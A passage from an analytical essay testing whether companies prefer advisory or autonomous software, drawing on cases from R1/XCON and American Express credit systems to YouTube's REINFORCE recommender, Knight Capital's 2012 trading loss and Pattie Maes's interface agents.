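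The 40% figure overstates how often R1 was wrong. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order data R1 received, and confusion by whoever filed the report. The last two were not R1's fault, so the system itself was at fault on roughly 24% of orders. On about 8% of orders, the reviewer objected to a correct diagram, a drawback of requiring approval that a buyer also has to consider. McDermott attributed the gap between test and practice to the test's use of only 50 orders, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. With nearly a quarter of its diagrams wrong, R1 needed a supervisor whether or not anyone at Digital preferred advice to action.

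In July 1980 a plant manager also complained that R1 added the missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about 20% of the total. The complaint shocked McDermott, because completing orders was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the plant assembled what it could from the parts on the order, then asked the customer whether to add the missing ones or ship the leftover components as spares. R1's diagram of a finished machine was useless for assembling a partial one. The developers changed R1 so that it configured each incomplete order a second time, leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing.

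The plant manager did want R1 to take less initiative, but only in adding parts to orders, because only the customer could decide to buy another part. The plant was not asking to approve more of R1's decisions about slots and cables. R1's ability to complete orders proved useful in sales offices, where the customer could still agree to pay for the added parts. McDermott's group later developed XSEL, which helped salespeople choose a customer's main components and then passed the order to R1 to add the cabinets, cables and other necessary parts.

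By 1984 the program had grown from about 750 rules to 2,500. Polit writes that it configured orders for every VAX-11 system that Digital made in the United States and had become an integral part of manufacturing. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* also reported that it configured almost every Digital computer. Polit writes that editors examined orders before XCON but does not say whether anyone still checked the diagrams. Digital had clearly handed the design work to the program, but it is less certain how far it had given up approval.

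McDermott had worried about this in 1981. Some of R1's supporters expected it to be free of bugs once finished, like an ordinary program, but McDermott thought of it as an expert, which would always make occasional mistakes. He wondered whether Digital, or any large corporation, would be "emotionally prepared to give a significant amount of responsibility" to software it knew to be fallible. His account gives some reason to expect that it would, because the caution he met at every stage faded as the program improved. Karnofsky predicted this pattern, in which autonomy follows trust, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for advice.

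### Credit decisions at American Express and AT&T Capital

Before American Express bought any AI, an ordinary computer system already approved most card charges without human involvement. It referred the rest to human authorizers, for example when a cardholder had no record of paid charges, or when the size or frequency of purchases suggested fraud. The company's first successful expert system, the Authorizer's Assistant, handled only these referred charges.

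*Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) describes the program as an adviser. It gathered the cardholder's past transactions and suggested polite questions for the authorizer to ask by telephone. It then recommended granting or refusing the charge, and showed how company policy justified each conclusion. In tests it handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, while human authorizers handled 85% correctly on average. It was also much faster in most cases, but it lacked common sense. It could not use what a shop's name implied about a purchase, or make allowances for a customer who explained that his wife had just had a premature baby.

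*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) reports that a few years later the Authorizer's Assistant resolved some of the referred charges automatically and sent the others to an authorizer with its advice. American Express may have delegated these decisions after seeing the test results, or Kingston may have described only an early version. Either way, people still handled the charges the program could not settle, where human common sense is most useful. According to *AI at AmEx* in Dr. Dobb's, the program did the work of 700 authorizers and saved an estimated tens of millions of dollars.

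The company's second system, the Credit Assistant, reviewed the accounts of cardholders who might not pay and helped analysts decide what to do about them. It ran across the United States from December 1991, and statistical models picked out the risky accounts for it to review. Analysts had previously needed 22 computer transactions on average to resolve a case, but the Credit Assistant collected and summarised the information in one. Its advice ranged from looking at the account again in a few weeks to cancelling the card, and it took account of state laws, since a debt collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine. Dr. Dobb's put the productivity gain at 20% and the savings at $1.4 million or more a year.

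The Credit Assistant was mainly an adviser at first, but American Express planned for it to do more. Dzierzanowski and colleagues describe scheduled enhancements that would let it decide some cases, write letters to cardholders and order further information. Managers also had a control panel they could use to let it resolve certain cases without human intervention when volumes were unexpectedly high.

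The control panel is the best evidence in this history of why the company kept an approval step. It suggests that managers valued the analysts' review when there was time for it, but not when it held up a queue. A manager who valued human decisions for their own sake would have had no reason to give them up on a busy day. The published account, written by two American Express employees and one employee of the software's vendor, describes what managers could do but not how often they did it. Still, American Express paid for a way to vary the program's authority, which would have been pointless if it wanted only advice.

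The company had also studied the success of the Authorizer's Assistant to decide where else to use such systems. One aim was "referral reduction," meaning software would make decisions that used to go to an analyst. The system was to give advice only when it could not handle an account automatically.

The Authorizer's Assistant also lasted. Hernandez (2001), in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, quotes an American Express director who said that the program had run around the clock since 1988 and that the original rules were still in production. Wiseman (2003), in *Authorization Assistance*, reproduces a developer's message that shows the company was still using the program but reviewing its future. Fifteen years of use suggests that the program was worth its cost.

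AT&T Capital, then the largest publicly held leasing and finance company in the United States, went further in its "small-ticket" business, which handled its smaller deals. From 1992 it built software to grant credit, manage customers' credit lines and collect overdue accounts in that business. *Automating Credit and Collections Decisions at AT&T Capital Corporation* reports that the company came to make 73% of its small-ticket credit-granting decisions automatically, including $685 million in new transactions a year. Operating costs fell by over $3.1 million a year. Better decisions raised business volume by $86 million a year and reduced bad-debt losses by $1.1 million.

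These savings come from all three sets of software together, so they do not measure how much removing the approval step saved. They show that the company could automate most of its small credit decisions without increasing its bad debts. The remaining 27% of decisions were not automatic, so AT&T Capital, like American Express, divided the work between software and people case by case.

Lenders were unusually well placed to make this division. They bore most of the losses from a bad decision themselves, could count them within months, and could absorb any single one. A customer who lets software spend money is in a weaker position. Fortune (2026) reported that American Express would cover erroneous purchases made by AI agents registered with it, taking on the part of the risk that might stop a cardholder from delegating. An American Express executive admitted that there had so far been about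 as many press releases about purchases by AI agents as actual transactions.

### Medical advice

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, the best-known medical expert system, in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. It asked the physician questions about the patient and gave each conclusion a number, called a certainty factor, showing how strongly the evidence supported it. In a blind evaluation in 1979, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's experts on infectious disease. Even so, hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, whereas companies put R1 and the Authorizer's Assistant into regular use.

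MYCIN was a Tool AI that gave advice and left the prescription to the physician. Its failure is therefore as much evidence against a general demand for advice as it is evidence that buyers do not want machines to make serious decisions. The useful question is why doctors did not want good advice.

Liability is one possible reason. A hospital might fear a lawsuit if a patient died after a doctor followed the program's advice, and a doctor might fear one for ignoring recorded advice that proved correct. Such fears explain well why nobody let MYCIN prescribe drugs by itself. They are a less convincing reason for refusing its advice, since doctors also consult textbooks and colleagues that can be wrong, and remain responsible for their own decisions.

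Doctors may also have distrusted the program. Durkin notes that a system recommending antibiotics would need to explain to the physician how it reached its recommendation. MYCIN could do this by listing the rules it had used. Such a list helps a doctor spot a bad rule but does little to reveal a missing one, and missing rules were a common cause of R1's errors.

The way doctors worked is probably the better explanation. MYCIN added a task to a physician's day, because after examining the patient and reading the laboratory results, the physician had to sit at a terminal and type in answers. The Credit Assistant, by contrast, fetched its own data from the company's databases and removed 21 of every 22 transactions. Another medical program, PUFF, supports this explanation. It used software derived from MYCIN to interpret lung-function tests and print a draft report for a physician to check and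 sign, and a San Francisco hospital used it routinely. PUFF also gave medical advice and raised similar problems of liability and trust, but it saved the physician some writing. This one comparison doesn't settle the matter, especially since an error in a lung-function report is less dangerous than an error in a prescription for meningitis.

Some health-care companies now market the need for human approval as an advantage. Availity, whose software helps American insurers decide whether to authorise treatments in advance, describes its AI product as "a recommendation engine, not a decisioning engine", meaning that it doesn't approve or deny requests by itself. Availity says this in answer to a question about bias and inappropriate denials, so it evidently expects insurers to worry about them. A wrongful denial can harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit or regulatory scrutiny, which is far more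 serious than a bad card charge. The insurers' staff could still be accepting the product's recommendations without checking them.

### Chemical plants and cement kilns

In industrial plants, companies bought both advisers and controllers, often for reasons that had little to do with whether a person or the system should decide. Kingston describes ESCORT, a system for control rooms where an alarm might sound every three or four minutes. About 80% of the alarms were false or came from a fault elsewhere in the plant, and the operator had to work out which ones mattered. ESCORT used a model of the plant's components and their connections to predict which alarms a given fault would set off. It used these predictions to find the real faults, then listed them by urgency. In 1989 British Petroleum was installing it at a chemical plant in Grangemouth, Scotland.

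ESCORT gave advice, but much of what it advised was repair work that software could not do, such as mending a valve. Nobody could have sold buyers an agent that did this work, so they were not choosing advice over action. A better test is a task where the program's output can operate the equipment. Durkin's example is NAVEX, which recommended control actions for the space shuttle and left people to take them. Errors there could be disastrous, and the buyer was NASA, a government agency.

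Cement makers, by contrast, bought systems that acted. A cement kiln heats limestone and clay until they fuse, and skilled operators used to run it by rules of thumb about temperature, fuel and airflow. Around 1980 the Danish engineering company F.L. Smidth began to sell controllers that applied such rules using fuzzy logic, which Durkin describes as a method of calculating with vague terms such as "hot" or "heavy." A fuzzy controller treats the kiln as hot to some degree, without needing an exact cutoff temperature, and reduces the fuel accordingly. It combines the results of several rules into a single setting.

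These controllers worked in a closed loop: they changed the kiln's settings, measured the effect and adjusted the settings again. Nobody approved each change, although an operator in the control room could take over. The controller was autonomous in that it ran for a long time between human decisions, but its goal was narrow, it could change only a few settings, and it could correct most mistakes at the next adjustment. Cement companies bought action here because they needed steady, small corrections, and a screen telling an operator to make them day and night would have been worth much less.

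### How typical these cases were

Published accounts of commercial software usually come from companies that are pleased with it, and are often written by the people who built it. A count of how many commercial expert systems advised and how many acted would be better evidence, but surveys of the period mostly classified them in other ways. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated shares of use by industry, with manufacturing at 34%, defence and other government agencies at 24% and finance at 18%, using a method it called "less than scientific." Buchanan's *Expert systems* (1986) listed about sixty programs that had reached field tests or routine use. Butler Cox (1987), a consultancy whose research included interviews with 58 organisations, concluded that expert systems were past the experimental stage.

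Cutter estimated that American organisations were running several hundred medium-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones for "more modest tasks" such as help desks and troubleshooting equipment. Employees use help-desk programs to decide what to suggest to callers, and technicians use troubleshooting programs to decide where to look, so most expert systems were probably Tool AI. But counting programs gives a help desk in one office the same weight as the Authorizer's Assistant, which did the work of 700 people. Counting decisions instead might give a very different result.

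Secrecy also affected which systems became known. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that most of the programs in operation were simple, and that even the most experienced companies had only eight to twelve in use. They had picked the companies for their experience and left out banks, which they thought were not yet ready to talk. They also found that companies disclosed less about a project the closer it came to giving them an advantage over their rivals. In 2001, a vendor of expert systems similarly complained to Hernandez that satisfied customers would not let him publicise their savings. If software that makes decisions by itself was more valuable than software that advises, it is underrepresented in the public record. The record may also omit companies that tried delegating decisions to software and regretted it. One known failure is a 1984 American Express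 system for handling exchange-rate fluctuations when moving money between countries. Dr. Dobb's attributes its collapse to an overly broad scope, office politics and a vendor accused of promising too much, and does not mention managers wanting to keep the decisions for themselves.

Some customers chose to pay for advice. Kingston describes a program from the British consultancy Robson Rhodes about dismissing employees. It asked about the employee, assessed whether a tribunal would consider a dismissal unfair and how much compensation the employer might owe, and recommended a procedure to follow. The program took one person four months to build and had sold over 100 copies by mid-1988. No sensible employer would have wanted it to dismiss people automatically, because each decision was rare, expensive to get wrong and hard to reverse. Reading the advice also took a manager far less time than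 a tribunal case would.

The dismissal program and the Authorizer's Assistant used similar technology in the same few years, but their buyers gave them very different amounts of authority. How serious an error would be and how many decisions had to be made explain the difference much better than any general preference for advice. Employers facing a tribunal wanted to decide for themselves, while lenders with thousands of small decisions kept people for the cases that the software handled badly. The first premise is false as a claim about all buyers, but it holds for decisions like dismissing an employee, where a company would want the final say even if the software were usually right.

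## Does human approval cost little? Recommenders, advertising and trading

The second premise says that human approval costs buyers little. This was plausible at American Express, because ordinary software had already approved most charges and people handled the rest. A video platform can't leave people a similarly manageable share of its decisions. The Chinese company Kuaishou has 400 million daily users, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes its recommender. If each user saw 100 videos a day and a reviewer needed five seconds to approve each choice, Kuaishou would need about seven million reviewers working eight hours a day. They would also be too slow, since the recommender answers a request in 36 milliseconds.

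Recommenders, automated advertising and high-speed trading all make too many decisions, too fast, for a person to approve each one. They are the hardest cases for the premise that human approval costs little, and they show where companies kept people involved once approving each decision became impractical.

### From predicting clicks to choosing sequences

A recommender system selects and ranks what each user sees. In large ones, a retrieval model usually picks candidates from the whole catalogue and a slower ranking model then sorts them, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers have typically trained these systems on immediate responses such as clicks.

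A system that predicts only clicks doesn't account for what happens after the click. Suppose 10% of people click on video A, watch for one minute and leave. Only 8% click on video B, but they stay for 20 minutes. Each display of A earns 0.1 minutes of viewing on average, and each display of B earns 1.6, but a click predictor ranks A first. Predicting watch time would fix this example, but it would miss the case where one video leads the viewer to watch three more. Reinforcement learning (RL) can credit the first video with that later viewing.

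Platforms care about this because small improvements are worth a lot to them. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a new model raised user retention on a short-video platform by about 0.162%, equivalent to roughly one million more daily users. No editor comparing two lists of videos could tell which one would have that effect. The share of such errors that a reviewer catches, *c* in the earlier approval calculation, is close to zero, so approval would not be worth paying for even if it took no time. An editor would still be useful for catching offensive videos.

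### YouTube's recommender, step by step

The best-documented early case is YouTube. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how Google applied REINFORCE, an established RL algorithm, to one of the site's retrieval models. They set up recommendation as a sequence of decisions with three parts:

- The state is a summary of the user's history. A neural network reads past recommendations and responses in order and updates the summary after each one, taking account of details such as the device and the time.
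- The action is a video to recommend, from a catalogue of millions.
- The reward reflects what the user does next, such as clicking and watching. A video that the user does not click earns nothing. The system adds up the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours.

For each state, the model gives every video a probability of being chosen. These probabilities are the model's policy, π. Training raises a video's probability in states where choosing it was followed by high rewards.

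An RL system that learns a game can play millions of practice rounds, but YouTube can find out how people respond to a recommendation only by showing it to them. The model therefore learned mostly from logs of earlier systems' recommendations, which contain far more examples of the videos those systems recommended most.

Chen and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, each worth its number in points. The old system chose item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system chose it. It picks items 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each. It picks the best item less than 5% of the time, no more often than the worst.

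The correction multiplies each logged example by π(*a*|*s*) / β(*a*|*s*), the probability that the new policy would take action *a* in state *s* divided by the probability that the old recommenders would have taken it. A good choice that the old recommenders rarely made now counts for more. With this correction, the simulated policy learned to choose item 10 every time.

YouTube's logs came from several recommenders, some of which the team did not control, so it trained a second output of the network to estimate β. The team also capped the correction weight at about 20, because a very large weight lets a few lucky examples dominate training. When it raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

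Another compromise limits the system's planning. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for every later recommendation, but these products vary so much that the team left them out. The model therefore scores a video by what followed it when older recommenders chose the rest of the session. It can learn that a video tends to start long sessions, but it does not plan a series of videos.

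The final adjustment, the "top-K" correction, accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. If the system draws *K* times, a video with probability π appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each training update by *K*(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With *K* = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video the model rarely picks, but only about 0.6 once π reaches 0.2. At that point the video already has a 97% chance of appearing on the page, and raising π further would only crowd out other good videos.

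The team tested each change on live users. Adding some randomness to the recommendations, to help the model learn about neglected videos, raised viewing time by 0.07%. Correcting for the logged data did not significantly change viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of recommendations from outside the most-recommended videos nearly tripled. The top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%.

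Gwern cites YouTube's move from predicting the next video to REINFORCE as a case of an agent replacing a tool. However, the old and new versions in each test used the same reward function, so the 0.85% gain came from a technical correction. It doesn't show the value of pursuing long-run reward instead of predicting clicks. Nobody had approved the older model's choices either, so YouTube had already delegated the decision before it changed what its software learned to maximise. The REINFORCE model was also only one of many that suggested videos, and a separate ranking model decided which suggestions reached the viewer.

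### Notifications at Facebook and videos at Kuaishou

Facebook made the comparison that is missing at YouTube. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's platform for applying RL to its products, including push notifications. Facebook's older system predicted how likely a user was to click on a notification or have a "meaningful interaction" because of it, combined these predictions into a score, and filtered out low-scoring notifications. The score did not show whether a notification changed anything, since the user might have opened Facebook anyway.

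For each candidate notification, the RL system estimates Q(send), the expected long-run reward after sending it, and Q(drop), the expected long-run reward after discarding it. For a keen user these might be 5.1 and 5.0, so sending adds little even though a click is likely. For an occasional user they might be 2 and 1, so sending adds more. The system converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1 and sends the notification if that number reaches a threshold. The reward counts the user's activity and interactions, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

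In a live test, the RL system at first performed as well as the old one, then did better as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Facebook replaced the old system with it for certain types of notification. Gauci and colleagues, most of them Facebook employees, report a significant improvement in activity but give no figure. Facebook also used RL for notifications to people who manage pages. Earlier models had increased these managers' activity but sent notifications they were less likely to click on, and the RL system avoided that trade-off.

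Kuaishou used RL on a much larger scale. Its first OneRec system replaced the retrieval and ranking stages with a single model that generates recommendations. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) found that the model roughly matched the company's existing system in a live test. Adding a step that picked the best of the model's outputs raised the time people spent in Kuaishou's two apps, by 0.54% in one and 1.24% in the other.

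The second version, OneRec-V2, learned directly from what users did. It compared how long a user played a video with how long the same user played others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter by this measure counted as successes, and a "dislike" counted as a failure. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, the new version raised time spent by a further 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in its "Lite" version.

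A preliminary test on a smaller model shows why a company would want such a system to act. When the model learned only from videos the older recommender chose, time spent rose, but users wrote about 5% fewer comments. When its training data included the results of its own recommendations, comments rose by 5% to 6% and nearly every other measure improved. Facebook found the same pattern with notifications. Both results support Gwern's argument that systems learn better from the consequences of their own actions, at least where each action takes few resources and the response arrives quickly.

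Neither result shows that companies want software to plan far ahead. OneRec-V2's reward covers how long someone plays a single video, a much shorter period than YouTube's 4 to 10 hours. Matveev and colleagues argue that the first OneRec's RL training made it agree with the company's ranking model without optimising long-term reward. Their alternative method plans over a whole listening session, but they tested it only on recorded data on music listening.

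Other companies pursue long-run engagement with simpler methods. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) describe a Netflix recommender that gives more weight in training to examples with high rewards, including rewards meant to reflect members' long-term satisfaction. They call this approach "robust and cost-efficient." *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest ranking models that receive extra predictions about how a recommendation will affect later engagement. Both systems did better than their predecessors in live tests.

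RL can also fail to improve engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that one RL method improved some reward scores offline but did not significantly change the main engagement measures in production. A modified method did raise engagement. Rawat (2026) finds in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that companies generally confine RL to narrow components of larger systems. Companies clearly want long-run engagement, and they use RL when it is the most convenient way to get it.

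### Is a recommender an agent?

A recommender chooses what to display without anyone's approval and learns from the results. Chen and colleagues say they build "RL agents," and they model the user as the environment in which the agent acts. But the recommender can only pick from a catalogue, and the user decides what to watch. Netflix's model, for example, can rank only titles that Netflix offers, and it cannot send an email or spend money.

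The answer also depends on the product. The five grading questions give different results for YouTube's home page, the kind of music stream Matveev and colleagues study, and Facebook's notifications.

| | YouTube's home page | Music stream | Facebook's notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | The list does; a video plays only if the viewer picks it | Yes, though the listener can skip | Yes |
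| Actions between checks | One page of suggestions | From one track to a whole session | All those sent until the user changes the settings |
| Goal and means | Clicks and viewing over several hours; millions of videos | Likes and listening over a session; any track in the catalogue | Activity on Facebook; send or drop |
| Can a person undo it? | The viewer can ignore the list | The listener can stop the track | No, the interruption has already happened |
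| Learned or written? | Learned from outcomes | Learned from outcomes | Learned from outcomes, with a penalty that staff set |

On the home page, the viewer gives the approval and the platform pays nothing for it, which is the only sense in which human approval is cheap here. In a music stream, the listener can only veto a track. This corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's undersea scale, where the computer goes ahead unless the person stops it. The notification system acts most freely of the three, although it can take only two actions.

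Like Google Maps, the home page is therefore a Tool AI for its user. For the platform, it is an Agent AI with a narrow set of actions, because no employee approves each list. The platform's choice is the better indicator of commercial demand, since the platform pays for the system and earns the revenue. That choice is good evidence that companies will delegate billions of small decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether they would delegate a decision with a wide range of possible actions.

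### Automated ad bidding

Advertisers delegate in a similar way. When someone opens a web page, an exchange may auction the advertising space in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each bid. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as a maximum cost per sale, and software calculates each bid.

A bad bid usually costs very little, and the budget caps the total loss, so the advertiser only needs to approve the budget and the goal. The software doesn't need to be very sophisticated either. Rawat reports that in Meta's bidding system, reinforcement learning only tunes the settings of a controller the company already had.

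### Trading and Knight Capital

Speed matters even more in trading. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices. When the share's value changes, the firm has to update its offer before somebody trades at the old price. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, while software can respond in well under a millisecond. If the software takes a tenth of a millisecond, removing a quarter-second approval makes the process about 2,500 times as fast. Gwern's illustration, in which a person accounts for half of the delay, therefore greatly understates how much human approval slows trading.

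Extra reviewers cannot shorten that delay, and a market maker that waited for approval would lose money as well as trade less often, because faster rivals would accept its outdated offers and leave it with the losing side of the trade. The second premise is therefore false for individual trades in market making. A pension fund that buys shares over several weeks is under much less time pressure, so a person can approve its purchases, though software will usually split them into many smaller orders and carry those out.

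Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, used software of that kind. On 1 August 2012 the software malfunctioned and lost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, explains what went wrong.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. In the preceding days, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did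 not retest Power Peg.

When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it therefore sent orders to the market without stopping. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost an average of over $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times, in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Within a year, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

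Human supervision failed during those 45 minutes. Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading, but they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

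Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising, since no high-frequency firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop, and people therefore struggle to intervene in time. That explains why the staff could not keep up once trading began, but not the lack of earlier checks. A second technician could have compared the eight servers before the market opened, when a few minutes' delay would have done no harm. Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails that morning with the error "Power Peg disabled," starting about an hour and a half before the opening, and nobody acted on them. Approving each trade would have been ruinously slow, but Knight did not require approval even for each software release, which would have taken little time.

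The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but no automatic limit for the whole firm. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed that limit in about a second.

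Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, whether its capital limits would automatically stop orders before they reached the market. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that other brokers should have controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally. Since January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules have gone further by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

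None of these measures brought back human approval of individual trades. Regulators imposed them, so they are only partial evidence of what buyers want, but a firm that can lose $460 million in a morning has its own reasons to want a limit that works. It has less reason to prevent harm to others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

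### The decisions that people kept

In all these businesses, the second premise holds only for the few decisions that govern the individual ones. Drexler would call the governing decisions strategic and the individual ones tactical, and companies have divided the work much as he would expect. Traders decide which strategies to run and how much capital to risk. Platforms decide what their recommenders should maximise and whether to launch a new version. Facebook also kept the volume of notifications close to its old level by adjusting the threshold for sending them.

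The choice of reward is strategic in Drexler's sense, because people can reasonably disagree about it and faster processing can't settle which result the company should prefer. Kuaishou compared two rewards for OneRec-V2. One combined several aims into a single score, while the other was based mainly on how long people played each video. In the main app, the combined score raised comments by 15.5% and time spent by 0.269%, while the playing-time reward raised comments by 0.9% and time spent by 0.299%.

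Companies have kept some of this control even as AI agents have begun to do the engineering. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose changes to a recommender, debate them and test them on recorded data, while people decide which versions to test on live users and which to release to everyone. The system completed 1,586 evaluations, but only nine launch records give live results for versions that engineers selected. Nine candidates are few enough for people to examine carefully, and they had good reason to, because the system sometimes treated random variation as improvement and then built on the mistake.

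However, people can keep a strategic decision and still lack control. Someone at Knight had chosen the $2 million limit, and senior staff had the authority to stop trading, but neither the limit nor that authority stopped the losses. When a system acts 1,500 times a second, people have to set its limits in advance and let software enforce them.

Recommenders raise a different problem for Drexler's distinction, because many tactical decisions can add up to a strategic one. Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 normally handled only part of the traffic. When an experiment sent it every request from a test group making up 1% of traffic, likes, comments and other interactions rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of videos too new to have much of a record fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite version. Each choice of video was trivial, but together they would have taken much of the audience away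 from new videos. Approving the videos one at a time would not have revealed this.

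## Will investors pay for autonomy before customers do? Software agents and driverless cars

Platforms and trading firms let software make decisions in businesses that already made money, so they could measure the benefit quickly. The third premise, that investors do not fund autonomy before customers do, concerns products with few or no buyers yet. Two industries provide a test. In the 1990s, companies developed software agents for consumers who had hardly heard of them. Since 2009, companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on driverless cars, much of it before they had many paying passengers.

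### An agent that learned when to act

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, led some of the best-known research on software agents. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes, one for email and one for scheduling meetings. Each began with very little knowledge and learned mainly by watching its user. When the user saved or deleted a message, the email agent stored that action with a description of the message, including the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user had replied.

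When a new message arrived, the agent calculated how much it differed from each stored one, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. It then consulted the closest few, for example five. Each was a vote for whatever the user had done with that message, and closer matches counted for more. The agent predicted the action with the highest score and calculated its confidence in the prediction:

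confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*N*

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the closest message that received the predicted action, and *n*₁ is the number of close matches that received it. *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the corresponding values for messages that received any other action, and *N* is the number of messages consulted. Suppose the user saved four of the five closest messages to a folder and deleted the other. If the closest saved message is at a distance of 0.2 and the deleted one is at 0.6, the agent's confidence in saving the new message is (1 − 0.05/0.6) × 5/5, or about 0.92.

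The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed the action in a report. With a do-it threshold of 0.9 for saving, the agent would file this message by itself. The same user might require 0.99 for deleting, which is harder to reverse.

The program was therefore a Tool AI for some messages and an Agent AI for others. Maes and Kozierok thought it unwise to give people a highly autonomous agent from the start. They wanted users to learn how the agent made decisions before trusting it to make more of them, and users could control this process with a single setting. Karnofsky later predicted that autonomy would follow trust in this way.

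In a 1995 Wired interview that Elon University has collected, Maes said she suspected her mail agent would become a product within two years. Firefly, a company she helped to found, sold a more modest product that recommended entertainment and told users about people with similar tastes, leaving users to decide what to do. This fits the view that buyers prefer advice, but recommending films was also easier to get right, since a bad suggestion did the user little harm.

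### Shneiderman's case for direct control

Maes's main critic was Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. In a direct-manipulation interface, people point at visible objects, see the effect of each action at once and can easily reverse it. He and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

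Shneiderman argued that software should make better use of human eyesight. One of his examples displayed the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. A viewer could immediately see how many cases had exceeded the 25-day limit. The display also contained odd lines, which Shneiderman's team first took for a bug. The lines represented young people whom police had brought in on the same day in drug raids in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person might notice.

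His objection to agents was mainly about responsibility. He said people tend to switch off an automatic system in an emergency if they cannot predict what it will do, and that this had happened in cockpits and nuclear control rooms. He also thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. As market evidence, he listed failed products such as Microsoft Bob, which had a playful "social" interface, and several programs that answered questions typed in ordinary English. But those products tried to make computers more conversational, so their failure is weak evidence about whether people would delegate work to software.

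Maes replied that people with too much to do have to delegate, however good their tools are. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want somebody else to repair it. She had chosen tasks in which mistakes would do little harm, because she expected it would be hard to make agents fully reliable. Recommending the wrong web page, for example, was "not a big deal."

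Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests, since he was thinking of control rooms and professional users, while she was thinking of amateurs on the web. Shneiderman accepted software that adapted out of sight, like the programs that adjust a car's engine, as long as the user could predict the result. Maes agreed that users had to understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Neither had sales figures showing how much people would pay to delegate, but investors had already put a good deal of money into testing that demand.

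### General Magic's travelling agents

General Magic, founded in 1990 as an offshoot of Apple, developed a programming language called Telescript. A Telescript agent was a small program that could travel across a network, run on another company's computer and return with the result. General Magic (1994) promoted these agents as able to perform tasks for their owners on different services. Fifteen large companies, including Apple, AT&T, Sony and Motorola, joined its alliance.

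In February 1995, General Magic offered the public 5.5 million shares at $14 each, or $77 million in all. According to Pen-Based Computing's *A Peek at General Magic's Public Offering* (1995), the company warned in its prospectus that there was "currently no established market" for the handheld communicators that ran its software, and that it expected no profit for at least several years. Investors bought the shares anyway, so the third premise was false in this case. But they were not investing in agents alone, since General Magic also made the communicators' operating system.

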